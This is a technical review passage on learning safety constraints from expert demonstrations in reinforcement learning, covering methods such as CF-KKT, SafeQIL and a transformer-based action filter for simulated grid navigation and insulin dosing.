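Offline methods learn from fixed datasets instead. ICSDICE, a 2024 method that Zhang, Chou and Chiu use as their main comparison, needs one dataset of expert trajectories and another of trajectories from policies that may have broken the constraint. From these, it constructs behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's and uses it to locate the unsafe regions. The learner doesn't explore, but someone must already have collected data without knowing whether the behaviour was safe. This is feasible in a driving simulator but not in a hospital, where it would mean giving patients insulin doses that might be unsafe.

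### Learning from imagined violations

Zhang, Chou and Chiu's method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), learns a constraint from the expert trajectories alone. KKT stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best solution of a constrained problem must satisfy. Suppose a driver wants to go as fast as possible but stays at exactly 50 km/h. She would gain by speeding up a little, so there must be a limit at 50. If she instead settled at a speed where neither speeding up nor slowing down would help, her speed would give no evidence of a limit.

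To write this down for a whole trajectory, let $f$ be the dynamics, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and let $c(s,a) \le 0$ mean that an action is permitted. Then define

$$L = \sum_t \Bigl[-r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_t\, c(s_t,a_t) + \nu_t^{\top}\bigl(s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

On an optimal trajectory, the gradient of $L$ with respect to the states and actions is zero, every $\lambda_t$ is at least zero, and $\lambda_t\, c(s_t,a_t) = 0$. The multiplier $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the constraint binds at time $t$, and it can be positive only where the expert is exactly at the limit. The multipliers $\nu_t$ account for the effect of each action on later states.

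When the designer knows the constraint's form and only one number is missing, these conditions can be enough to recover it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu fitted a dynamics model to a single expert trajectory in each of four simulated tasks and solved for the missing number. For a running robot that had to stay to the right of −3.0 on a track, they recovered −2.98. For a drone avoiding a sphere, they recovered the exact size. They did worse on a four-legged robot with the same limit as the runner, estimating −2.05, which would forbid nearly a metre of safe ground if the track is measured in metres. Given the same constraint form and additional data, ICSDICE estimated −1.23 for the runner and −3.99 for the four-legged robot. The −3.99 estimate is the more dangerous error because it permits positions beyond the true limit.

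If the form is unknown, CF-KKT represents the constraint as a neural network and trains it in two ways, one of which pushes the network towards satisfying the optimality conditions on the demonstrations. The full conditions were numerically unstable, so CF-KKT applies a simplified version to one transition at a time. This loses part of the connection between an action and its later consequences.

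The other part supplies examples of what to forbid. The program takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, makes 64 variants by randomly changing the actions, and runs each variant through the learned dynamics model. If a variant scores higher than the expert's actions, counting the estimated value of what follows, the counterfactual lemma implies that it should contain a forbidden step. Training raises the constraint's average value along the whole variant, although the lemma implies only one violation. When the researchers checked the selected variants against the true constraints, between 75% and 100% of the states were violations, so this shortcut is mostly reasonable, but it mislabels some early steps. For the running robot, none of the selected variants broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% had crossed the limit by the last.

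Neither part works well alone. Trained only on the imagined violations, the network ranked states fairly well by danger but rejected every transition in the test data in all five robot tasks. Trained only on the optimality conditions, it was too permissive in four of the five tasks and ranked states little better than chance in four. With both, the share of transitions it admitted was off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the imagined violations alone and 23 for the optimality conditions alone. The imagined violations help the network tell safe states from unsafe ones, and the optimality conditions help it set the limit correctly.

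#### Mazes and simulated robots

Zhang, Chou and Chiu compared the learned unsafe regions with the true ones in four two-dimensional mazes. They divided the area the two regions share by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425, even though ICSDICE also had 7,000 transitions that might include violations. For every method, the researchers counted the highest-scoring 15% of the maze as unsafe, so the comparison tests how well a method ranks positions but not whether it can estimate the size of the unsafe region.

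They then planned routes through the learned maps. In the maze with a single disc-shaped obstacle, routes based on ICSDICE spent 14% of their time steps in the unsafe region, and those based on CF-KKT spent 8%. Routes based on the true map spent none there, so these violations come from errors in the learned constraint. In the other mazes, even the true map led to some violations because the controller following the route cut corners.

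The harder test used five robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In every task, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint violated the true constraint less often than those trained with ICSDICE's, by between 34.6% and 96.8% on average. A four-legged robot with a speed limit exceeded it on 2.8 steps per 1,000 instead of 87.5, but its return was about a tenth lower. Return was higher on two of the other tasks and lower on the remaining two. The learned constraint was still far from reliable on some tasks. A two-legged walker exceeded its speed limit on 74 steps per 1,000, and the running robot was beyond its boundary on 54, with large differences between training runs.

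These policies were also trained on data that CF-KKT did not use to learn the constraint. To match the earlier benchmark, the researchers included transitions from less skilled policies, after removing any transitions that violated the learned constraint. The experiment shows that CF-KKT can learn a useful constraint without unsafe data, but not that a whole agent can be trained to perform this well without such data.

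### From a constraint to a filter

A constraint function can identify a dangerous state, but a filter also has to find a safe action. Control engineers often use a control barrier function for this. It assigns each state a number $B(s)$ that is positive inside the safe region and negative outside, and it requires

$$\dot{B}(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(B(s)\bigr) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If $B$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres and $\alpha(B) = B$, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, a robot half a metre away at half a metre per second, and a robot at the edge not at all. When a controller proposes an action that breaks this rule, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it.

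Yang and Sibai learn $B$ by putting such a filter inside the ICRL loop. In each round, they pass a known task controller's actions through the current filter in simulation. They update the constraint by comparing the resulting states with the expert's, then use it to relabel simulated states and retrain the filter. This avoids the compute-intensive step of training a new policy by reinforcement learning, but it requires the system's equations of motion. It also requires a threshold on the constraint's value to label states safe or unsafe, and the results depend heavily on this threshold.

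In three of their four systems, fewer than 2% of runs with the learned filter ended in a collision. The fourth, a simulated drone, crashed in 17.1% of runs, against 1.5% with a filter trained on the true labels. Retraining the filter in every round, instead of using a faster approximation until the last round, reduced the crash rate to 9.3%. Two earlier methods, which don't use the task controller to work out what the expert avoided, crashed the drone in 66% and 75% of runs. One treats states as unsafe if they are reached by actions the expert would be unlikely to take, and the other treats states at the border of the demonstrated region as unsafe. These results suggest that filters that treat unusual states as unsafe can perform badly, though the drone experiment tests only two such filters.

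An earlier method, *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018), restricts actions directly. It trains a network that maps the state to a few linear limits on the action, such as a maximum acceleration towards a nearby wall. The network learns from examples of good actions, which must satisfy every limit, and bad actions, which must break at least one. During reinforcement learning, the program replaces any action outside the limits with the nearest one inside.

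In their first experiment, a person steered an agent through a small maze 500 times. These trips supplied only good examples, so the researchers created bad ones by finding moves from the recorded positions that would hit an obstacle and by reversing the person's own moves. This more than tripled the dataset. An agent with the resulting limits earned higher rewards at the start, because it avoided most collisions, and also at the end. But the method requires knowing where the obstacles are, and reversing a move isn't a sensible way to find danger in most tasks.

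Their full algorithm, CERES, therefore finds both kinds of example by trial and error. If the agent crashes, the last action was clearly bad, but the mistake may have come earlier, for instance when a car failed to brake in time. To check, CERES starts a separate recovery policy from each uncertain state and runs it for a set number of steps. If the policy avoids failure, the action that led to that state was good; if it fails repeatedly, the action was bad. CERES thus estimates experimentally which states make failure unavoidable. It needs no expert and no model of the dynamics, but it has to crash many times and return the environment to the exact states being tested, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a patient.

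### Rules that people can read

Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, make the constraint readable as well as explicit. They fit a decision tree that predicts the expert's action from the state, and turn its branches into rules such as "if the pole leans right and is still falling, push the cart right". They keep a rule only if it covers enough of the recorded states and nearly always matches the expert's action in those states. In one of their settings, the thresholds were at least 0.5% of the recorded states and a 95% match. If the agent chooses an action that breaks a rule, a safety layer replaces it with the one the rule prescribes.

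On a pole-balancing task, an untrained agent scored between 8 and 95 by acting at random. With the full set of rules, it often matched the expert, and even its bad episodes scored around 167. This shows that the rules contain much of the task as well as its safety limits. If an expert always picks one of two safe actions, the safety layer blocks the other, which leaves the agent little room to improve on the expert's strategy, much as in behaviour cloning.

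A lunar landing task exposed a related problem. The expert tried to reach the landing pad even from far away, and the rules forced the novice into the same risky manoeuvres, which it couldn't complete. Landing outside the pad would have been safer. On a more complex walking task the rules didn't help at all, partly because the expert itself kept falling. Müller and colleagues suggest recording demonstrations only in critical situations, so that the rules reflect how the expert avoids harm rather than how it pursues the goal. They also point out that the rules can prevent every wrong decision only if the demonstrations cover every critical state. The expert can at least read the rules to look for missing cases, although the list doesn't show which cases are missing.

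### Safety inside the value estimates

SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, never produces a separate constraint. It trains a network $\phi(s)$ to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations, then changes the reward from which the agent learns its Q-values to

$$R(s,a) = \phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \bigl(1-\phi(s)\bigr) \log \phi(s).$$

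An action worth 1 point counts for about 0.89 in a familiar state with $\phi = 0.9$, but about −4.5 in an unfamiliar state with $\phi = 0.01$. SafeQIL also penalises Q-values in unfamiliar states if they exceed the value of a demonstrated step that it retrieves for comparison. The agent can still learn to return from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one, because later rewards raise the value of the actions that lead there.

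SafeQIL is an implicit method, like the Safety Transformer. An engineer could plot $\phi$ on its own, but $\phi$ measures only how much a state resembles the demonstrations. The decision about how much risk to accept is in the Q-values, where it is mixed with the reward of one task, so an agent with another task can't use them. Papadopoulos and Vouros also state that they don't infer an explicit constraint set. Unlike a filter, SafeQIL doesn't block anything. The agent learns by acting in the environment and can enter unsafe states until its Q-values steer it away.

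The researchers tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that ignores safety, and VICRL, a version of ICRL that estimates a probability distribution over constraints. Each entry gives the average reward per episode, followed by the safety cost:

| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
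| Reach a goal among obstacles | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% relative to SAC across the four tasks. VICRL, which infers the constraint explicitly, had a lower cost than SafeQIL in three of them, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than explicit constraint inference. SafeQIL's advantage is that it balances reward and cost better, since VICRL's safety came with much lower rewards when pressing buttons and pushing objects. Neither method is close to the human demonstrators, who incurred no cost and got higher rewards than SafeQIL in three tasks.

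More demonstrations didn't close this gap. When the researchers collected up to eight times as many demonstrations on two of the tasks, nearly all the methods became less reliable. They suspect the demonstrator's habits drifted between sessions, leading to conflicting actions in similar states. If so, larger sets of expert demonstrations may need sorting by expert or by period before a method can learn a single constraint from them.

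### What each method needs

The methods that avoid unsafe data and online exploration usually require more knowledge, such as the reward or the dynamics. In the table, "unsafe data" means violations that someone must supply or the learner must commit to learn the constraint (or, for SafeQIL, the policy).

| Method | Reward | Dynamics | Optimal experts | Unsafe data | Online interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
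| Online ICRL | Known | No model needed | Nearly optimal | May arise during training | Yes |
| ICSDICE | Recorded in the data | No model needed | Yes | Yes, in a second dataset | No |
| CF-KKT | Known, with its gradient | Learned from the demonstrations | Yes, at least locally | No | No |
| Shah and colleagues | Learned from known features | Known | Nearly optimal, each by their own preferences | No | No |
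| Yang and Sibai | Replaced by a known task controller | Known | Must follow the controller except for safety | Only in simulation | Only in simulation |
| CERES | Observed during training | No model, but resets to chosen states | No experts needed | Yes, from its own failures | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues | Not needed for the rules | Not needed | Safe and competent | No | Not for the rules |
| SafeQIL | Observed during training | No model needed | Safe, and performing the same task | May arise during training | Yes |

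## A transformer trained on safe trajectories as an action filter

The Safety Transformer learns only from safe trajectories. At each step $t$, it takes the history $H_t = (s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$ of states the agent has visited so far and assigns a safety score $P(a \mid H_t)$ to each available action $a$. The filter permits the actions whose scores exceed a threshold $\tau$. The agent picks one of these, and the program adds the resulting state to the history.

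Fiorino built two versions of the filter. One filters the actions of an agent that crosses a 5-by-5 grid from corner to corner, past two fixed traps and a moving one. The other limits the insulin doses an agent can give to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

| | Grid navigation | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Cells visited | Glucose readings and past doses |
| Actions | 5 (four moves and a pause) | 15 infusion rates |
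| Encoder | 4 layers, 8 heads | 6 layers, 8 heads |
| Training data | 325 safe trajectories of 25 steps | 900 safe trajectories of 362 steps |
| Loss | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
| Threshold $\tau$ | 0.15 | 0.05 |

### From a history to a score

Cells on the grid have coordinates (row, column), counted from zero at the top left. In one of Fiorino's examples, the agent has wandered for 14 steps and is waiting in cell (2,3). The model assigns probabilities of 0.329 to north, 0.325 to east, 0.328 to pausing, 0.009 to south and 0.010 to west. With a threshold of 0.15, the agent may go north, go east or pause.

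To compute these scores, the model first turns each state in the history into a vector, a list of numbers whose values it learns in training. It then passes the vectors through the encoder of a transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Fiorino leaves out the original design's decoder, which writes the translation word by word, because the filter doesn't generate text.

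The encoder's central operation is self-attention, which lets each step of the history draw information from all the others. Three learned matrices turn each step's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one step's query with another step's key measures how relevant the other step is. With the queries, keys and values of all steps stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

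$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns any list of numbers $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into positive shares $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ that add up to one. If the latest step's relevance values for a three-step history are 2, 0 and 0 after scaling, the softmax gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the latest step's new vector is the average of the three values with these weights.

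The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the relevance values from growing with the length of the keys. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the division, keys of length 64 would typically give values around 8 in magnitude, and the softmax would often put nearly all the weight on a single step. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes the gradients too small for training to work well.

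A model with eight heads does all this eight times in parallel, each time with its own matrices, and combines the results. One head could compare the last two glucose readings while another adds up recent doses, although any such roles are learned in training. Each layer also passes every step's vector through a small feedforward network. After the last layer, a two-layer network produces one number per action, and a softmax turns these numbers into the safety scores.

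Self-attention ignores order, so the model adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues found that learned position vectors and fixed ones made from sine waves gave nearly identical results, but they preferred the sine waves because these might work on sequences longer than any in training. Learned vectors can't be expected to do this, and the grid model's training sequences end at 25 steps. Fiorino caps the agent's episodes at 24 steps because the scores would be invalid beyond the training range.

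An encoder also lets each position draw on later ones, so a model given a whole recording could look up where the demonstrator went next. Training therefore has to use histories that end before the move being predicted. A recording of 25 cells supplies 24 such histories, so the 325 recordings supply about 7,800.

### Two losses and an unexplained target

Training compares the model's scores $p$ with a target distribution $q$ for the same history. The two versions use different losses, but the losses are closely related:

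$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q_a \log \frac{q_a}{p_a} = -\sum_a q_a \log p_a + \sum_a q_a \log q_a.$$

The first sum on the right, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy. The last sum doesn't depend on the model, so the same scores minimise both losses if the targets are the same. What the model learns therefore depends on the targets, and Fiorino doesn't explain how he built them.

The simplest target is 1 for the action the demonstrator took and 0 for the rest. Suppose 100 recordings reach the same situation, and the demonstrator goes north in 60 of them and east in 40. The total loss is $-60 \log p_{\text{north}} - 40 \log p_{\text{east}}$, which is lowest when north scores 0.6 and east scores 0.4. The model therefore learns how often safe demonstrators take each action.

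Another possible target divides the score evenly among all the safe actions, including those the demonstrator didn't take. But constructing this target requires knowing which other actions are safe, which is the constraint the filter was supposed to learn.

The grid examples look more like even targets. In one of them, four safe actions score 0.248, 0.248, 0.248 and 0.247. The training set has an average of only about 15 recorded moves for each safe cell at each time step, and demonstrators choosing freely would rarely divide these so evenly among four actions, though they may have balanced their choices on purpose. In the start cell, the model gives all five actions 0.2, although north and west lead off the grid. Presumably these two actions leave the agent in place, just as a pause does. All three would look the same in a recording that lists only cells, so the targets must also depend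 on either the recorded moves or a rule for deciding which moves are safe.

On the other hand, Fiorino worries that an imbalanced dataset could lower the score of a safe action, which makes most sense if scores reflect the demonstrators' choices. Cross-entropy on recorded doses is also the standard way to train a model to predict a demonstrator's next action. The filter is meant to need only safe recordings, which is possible only under this interpretation.

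### Why the filter needs a history

The moving trap cycles through cells (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), staying three steps in each. In the example above, the agent crossed (2,2) at step 10, when the trap was two rows away. At step 14 the agent is just east of (2,2), and the trap will arrive in that cell at step 15, so going west would be fatal. A filter that received only the current cell as input would have to treat west the same way at every visit. It would either always block the move, which is safe two thirds of the time, or always permit it, though it is fatal a third of the time.

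The filter doesn't need the agent's full path to avoid this trap, though. The trap moves on a fixed schedule, so the current cell and time step are enough. The model can get both from the last entry and the length of the history. A table of counts with one row for each of the 22 safe cells at each of 24 steps would have 528 rows, and the recordings could fill most of it. Fiorino's reinforcement learning agent receives just the row, the column and the time step. The grid task therefore can't show that self-attention extracts any useful information from the path beyond the current cell and time step.

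If the model receives a history, the designer still doesn't need to know that time matters. But the model then has to learn to ignore the route taken, using recordings that cover very few of the possible routes.

With insulin, the path does matter. A glucose reading of 110 mg/dL is reassuring if the patient has had little insulin lately, but after an hour of high doses, the patient's glucose may be about to fall sharply. The doses can't be determined from the readings alone, so this version takes both as input.

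If a safety limit applies to a whole trip, an agent's past actions can affect which actions are allowed next, even when the current state is fully known. Suppose an agent is allowed a total crash risk of 5% and has two shortcuts ahead, each with a 3% risk. Either is acceptable alone, but taking both carries a 5.9% risk, so the agent may take the second only if it skipped the first. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives a similar example and points out that common shields use only the current state.

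#### Copying the last dose

Giving a model its demonstrators' past actions creates a new risk, because the model may learn to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who brakes at every step until a red light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A model that always repeats the previous action predicts every step but one correctly, yet a car that follows it never starts moving. In six simulated robot tasks, Wen and colleagues found that the imitators' actions were easier to predict from their previous actions than the experts' were. Access to history made the imitators better at predicting held-out expert actions but worse at the task, so a standard accuracy check would not reveal the problem.

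If the model merely copies the previous dose, the filter would block any change in dose. Suppose the recorded doses usually stay the same for an hour, which is 20 steps in the simulator. A model that has learned only this pattern gives the previous dose a score of 0.95 and the other 14 doses a combined 0.05. None of those 14 can exceed the threshold of 0.05, so the filter would make the agent repeat its last dose even as the patient's glucose fell.

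Fiorino doesn't report how long doses stay constant in his recordings, and frequent changes would largely remove the danger. Evidence from robot imitation is also mixed. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding history often hurts imitation, and that long sequences can mislead a model through irrelevant patterns over time, even when the sequences contain no actions, which could affect the grid filter too. But *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that newer policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise make too little use of past actions. One could check the insulin filter by holding the glucose history fixed, changing the last few doses and seeing whether the permitted set simply follows them.

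### What a safety score measures

The scores, which Fiorino calls predicted safety probabilities, have to add up to one across the actions, so each score is an action's share of the total rather than its probability of being safe. If five actions are all perfectly safe, each has a safety probability of 1 but a score of only 0.2. If only two are safe, each scores 0.5, although neither is any safer than before.

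Bayes' rule shows how the share relates to safety. Let $S$ be the event that a run stays safe to its end. The training set contains only such runs, so a model that learns the demonstrators' choices estimates

$$P(a \mid H_t, S) = \frac{P(S \mid a, H_t)\; P(a \mid H_t)}{P(S \mid H_t)}.$$

A designer wants to know $P(S \mid a, H_t)$, the probability that the run stays safe after action $a$. The score multiplies this probability by $P(a \mid H_t)$, the demonstrators' tendency to take that action, and divides by a term that is the same for every action. The score is therefore proportional to the probability of staying safe only if the demonstrators try all actions equally often. The scores do rank actions by safety if the runs are generated by acting at random and the unsafe ones are discarded. But if the demonstrators are experts who never fail, $P(S \mid a, H_t)$ is 1 for every action they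 take, and differences between the scores reflect only how often they take each one.

Suppose the demonstrators take four safe actions equally often and a fifth, equally safe, half as often. The fifth scores

$$\frac{0.5}{4 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11,$$

and a threshold of 0.15 blocks it. Now suppose they try all five equally often, but the fifth leads to disaster half the time. Half of its runs drop out of the training set, so it also scores 1/9. The filter can't tell an action that is safe but unpopular from one that fails every second time.

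The filter blocks the dangerous action in this example, but it wouldn't if only one other action were safe and the remaining three were always fatal. The same dangerous action would then score $0.5/1.5$, or 0.33, and pass easily. This can't happen on the grid, where nothing is random and a given action at a given time is either safe or not. It can happen in insulin dosing, because the same dose may turn out well on one run and badly on the next.

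### Choosing the threshold

Fiorino starts from the ideal case, in which all safe actions have equal scores and unsafe ones score close to zero. With $|A_S|$ safe actions, each scores $1/|A_S|$, so he sets

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|A_S|}.$$

The number of safe actions in a state isn't known in advance, so a fixed threshold must suit the state with the most safe actions, where the scores are lowest. That gives 0.2 for the five actions on the grid and about 0.067 for the 15 doses. Because real data are uneven, a safe action's score can fall slightly below these ideal values, and the filter would then reject it. Fiorino therefore lowers the thresholds to 0.15 and 0.05, three quarters of the ideal values. He warns that lowering the grid threshold to 0.05 would make the filter more likely to admit unsafe actions.

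This margin is narrow where many actions are safe. On the grid, with five safe actions, the filter passes an action only if the demonstrators take it at least 71% as often as each of the others. With 15 safe doses, the figure is 74%, so a filter trained on a clinician who uses one dose half as often as each of the other 14 would forbid that dose.

A threshold relative to the highest score avoids this dependence on the number of safe actions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used one in their discrete version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline method. They train a network $G(a \mid s)$ by cross-entropy to predict which action the dataset contains in state $s$, and allow an action only if

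$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{b}\, G(b \mid s)} > \tau.$$

The unpopular safe action from the example passes with their $\tau$ of 0.3, because its score is half the highest. The next table shows how often a safe action must appear in the recordings, compared with each of the other safe actions, to pass either rule on the grid. The figures apply when the demonstrators take the other safe actions equally often.

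| Safe actions in the state | Fixed threshold of 0.15 | Relative threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 30% |
| 4 | 53% | 30% |
| 3 | 35% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 30% |

The relative rule is more lenient than the fixed threshold where the agent has many safe options and stricter where it has only two. It isn't clearly safer, though, because among five actions it also allows the one that fails half the time, which the fixed threshold blocks.

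BCQ can tolerate this because its rule is meant to prevent errors in value estimates. In offline learning, the maximum in the Q-learning update also covers actions that the dataset never contains in that state. The network may greatly overestimate their value, and since the agent can't try them, nothing corrects the error. BCQ therefore excludes rare actions, whether or not they are dangerous. Wrongly admitting one makes the value estimates worse, whereas the same mistake in an insulin filter may harm a patient. The value of 0.3 that Fujimoto and colleagues used for Atari games is therefore a poor guide to the right threshold for a safety filter.

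Their results do show that such a rule can limit performance. On nine Atari games, BCQ did better than the other methods they trained on the same data, but on most games it only matched the agent that had produced the data, run without its random exploration. They describe this as closer to robust imitation than to genuine reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if the recorded behaviour never includes the best action in some state, BCQ can't discover it however large the dataset is. An agent behind a Safety Transformer has the same limitation, unless the network happens to generalise to the missing action.

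In a deterministic environment, it shouldn't matter how often an action appears, because a single safe recording proves that the action was safe in that situation. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes density constraints, which keep the agent close to the frequencies in the data, from support constraints, which only require that each action's probability in the data exceed some $\epsilon$. Fiorino's rule has the form of a support constraint, but its threshold of three quarters of the ideal score makes it depend heavily on frequency. In his printed examples, the unsafe actions score at most 0.010, so a threshold of 0.05 would have separated them from the safe ones just as well. Whether it would do so in every state depends on how high unsafe actions can score, which a designer could only measure with a set of known unsafe actions.

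#### When no action is safe

Shields that compute actual probabilities can also use fixed or relative thresholds, with more information to base them on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), each action's value is the probability of ending in an unsafe state even if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. A fixed threshold caps this risk, while a relative one compares each action with the safest available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both. Its shield normally allows every action that keeps the agent safe for a set number of steps with at least a chosen probability. If no action qualifies, it allows only those nearly as safe as the safest one.

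The Safety Transformer can't recognise such an emergency. Five scores that add up to one can't all be below 0.2, so at least one action always exceeds the threshold of 0.15, even if every action is fatal. The same holds for 15 doses and a threshold of 0.05. The permitted set therefore can't be empty in either case, however the environment behaves. Fiorino's training program stops an episode if the set is empty, and he notes that this never happened in his experiments, though he suggests that the environments' behaviour may be the reason.

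The filter also cannot detect when the model is uncertain. In an unfamiliar state, the model may give each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, which is also its output when all five are safe, so the filter permits them all.

The right threshold also depends on the number of actions. Halving the spacing between doses would turn 15 levels into 29. If all 29 were safe and the transformer gave them equal probability, each would get 0.034, and a threshold left at 0.05 would block them all.

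### How far safety and reward are separate

Fiorino says the design structurally decouples safety from performance. This is true in that the Safety Transformer never receives a reward and doesn't change while the agent learns, so one filter could serve agents with different tasks and learning algorithms. He also says that filtering doesn't reduce the agent's final performance, but whether this is true depends on how good the filter is.

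*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the long-run reward a safe agent can achieve. Like the water tank's shield, this filter intervenes exactly when an action could take the agent out of the region where it can stay safe forever. The filter makes every policy safe, so no filtered policy can earn more reward than the best safe policy. It also never interferes with that best policy, so an agent behind the filter can still learn it.

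The proof thus needs a filter that never accepts an unsafe action or rejects a safe one. A learned filter may still come close. In two simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues also tried an approximate filter, a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe. It let some violations through, but agents trained with it earned returns at least as high as those of unfiltered agents. However, their network approximates the whole safe region, whereas the Safety Transformer approximates what demonstrators do inside it.

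This difference can reduce the agent's reward. The fastest route across the grid goes east from cell (2,3) at step 5. If the demonstrators paused every time they were recorded in that cell at that step, the filter may block the move east, and the agent then can't learn the fastest route, whatever the reward. Fiorino therefore asked his demonstrators to cover as many safe cells and moves as possible.

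The demonstrators' goals also affect the scores through the factor $P(a \mid H_t)$. Clinicians who aim for a glucose level near 120 mg/dL will rarely give doses that hold it at 170, although 170 is within the safe range. A filter trained on their records may block those doses, which would impose the clinicians' preference as a safety limit on an agent with a different goal.

Oh and colleagues also assume that the filter's response depends only on the current state. The insulin filter uses the whole history, but the agent receives only the latest glucose reading. The filter can therefore permit a dose at one reading and block the same dose when that reading recurs, and nothing in the agent's input distinguishes the two cases. The guarantee that learning converges to the best safe policy doesn't cover this case.

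Safety and reward overlap most clearly in the insulin task. The filter's recordings all stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the agent's reward uses the same limits. A reading between 90 and 150 earns 0.8 points and any other reading within the limits earns 0.5, while a reading of 60 loses 3 points. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to learn the safety limits from its reward, with or without a filter. A reward that conflicted with the limits, such as one for using as little insulin as possible, would be a harder test of the separation between safety and reward.

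## Other sequence models that learn safety from data

Fiorino trains the Safety Transformer on safe trajectories alone. Most other sequence models for safe control also learn from unsafe behaviour, which someone has to label. The labels range from a cost for every step to a single label for a whole trajectory. Some of these models choose the agent's action, while others only evaluate an action that a separate policy has proposed.

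### Asking for a return and a cost

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treat offline reinforcement learning as a prediction task. They write each recorded trajectory as a sequence of tokens,

$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T),$$

where the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end. A transformer learns to predict each action from the tokens before it, and so learns which actions preceded high returns and which preceded low ones. At run time, the user sets $\hat{R}_1$ to the return they want. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received, and the transformer predicts the next action from the remaining target and the recent history.

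A model trained this way can do better than the recordings it learned from. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained one on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step not spent at the goal. When they set the target to the highest possible return, the model generated shortest paths.

The Decision Transformer accounts for a crash only if the crash lowers the return. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a fourth token to each step, the cost-to-go $\hat{C}_t$, which is the sum of the costs from step $t$ to the end. For example, a user who wants a return of 80 at a cost of at most 10 sets the targets to 80 and 10. If the first step has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the targets become 78 and 9. The user can choose a new cost target for each run without retraining, whereas a Lagrangian method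 fixes its limit before training. *CORMA* (2026) extends the approach to several constraints at once.

This design needs a cost label on every recorded step for training, and a way to measure the cost at run time so that it can update the target. A glucose monitor could supply this cost, but nobody has a cost function for driving too close to an unsteady cyclist.

The return and cost targets can conflict, so adding the cost token isn't enough to make the model safe. Suppose the best recorded trajectory with a cost of at most 10 earned a return of 80, and a user asks for a return of 100 at the same cost. The model has seen no example of this and may exceed the cost target to reach the return. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore add a copy of the best safe trajectory to the dataset, labeled with a return of 100 and a cost of 10. The model then learns to imitate that trajectory when the request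 is impossible. They also make the model predict a distribution over actions instead of a single action.

The next table shows their averages over five simulated robot tasks. A return of 0 matches the worst trajectory in the dataset, and 100 matches the best. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| The same without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 |
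| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier | 79.5 | 2.67 |
| Behaviour cloning on safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

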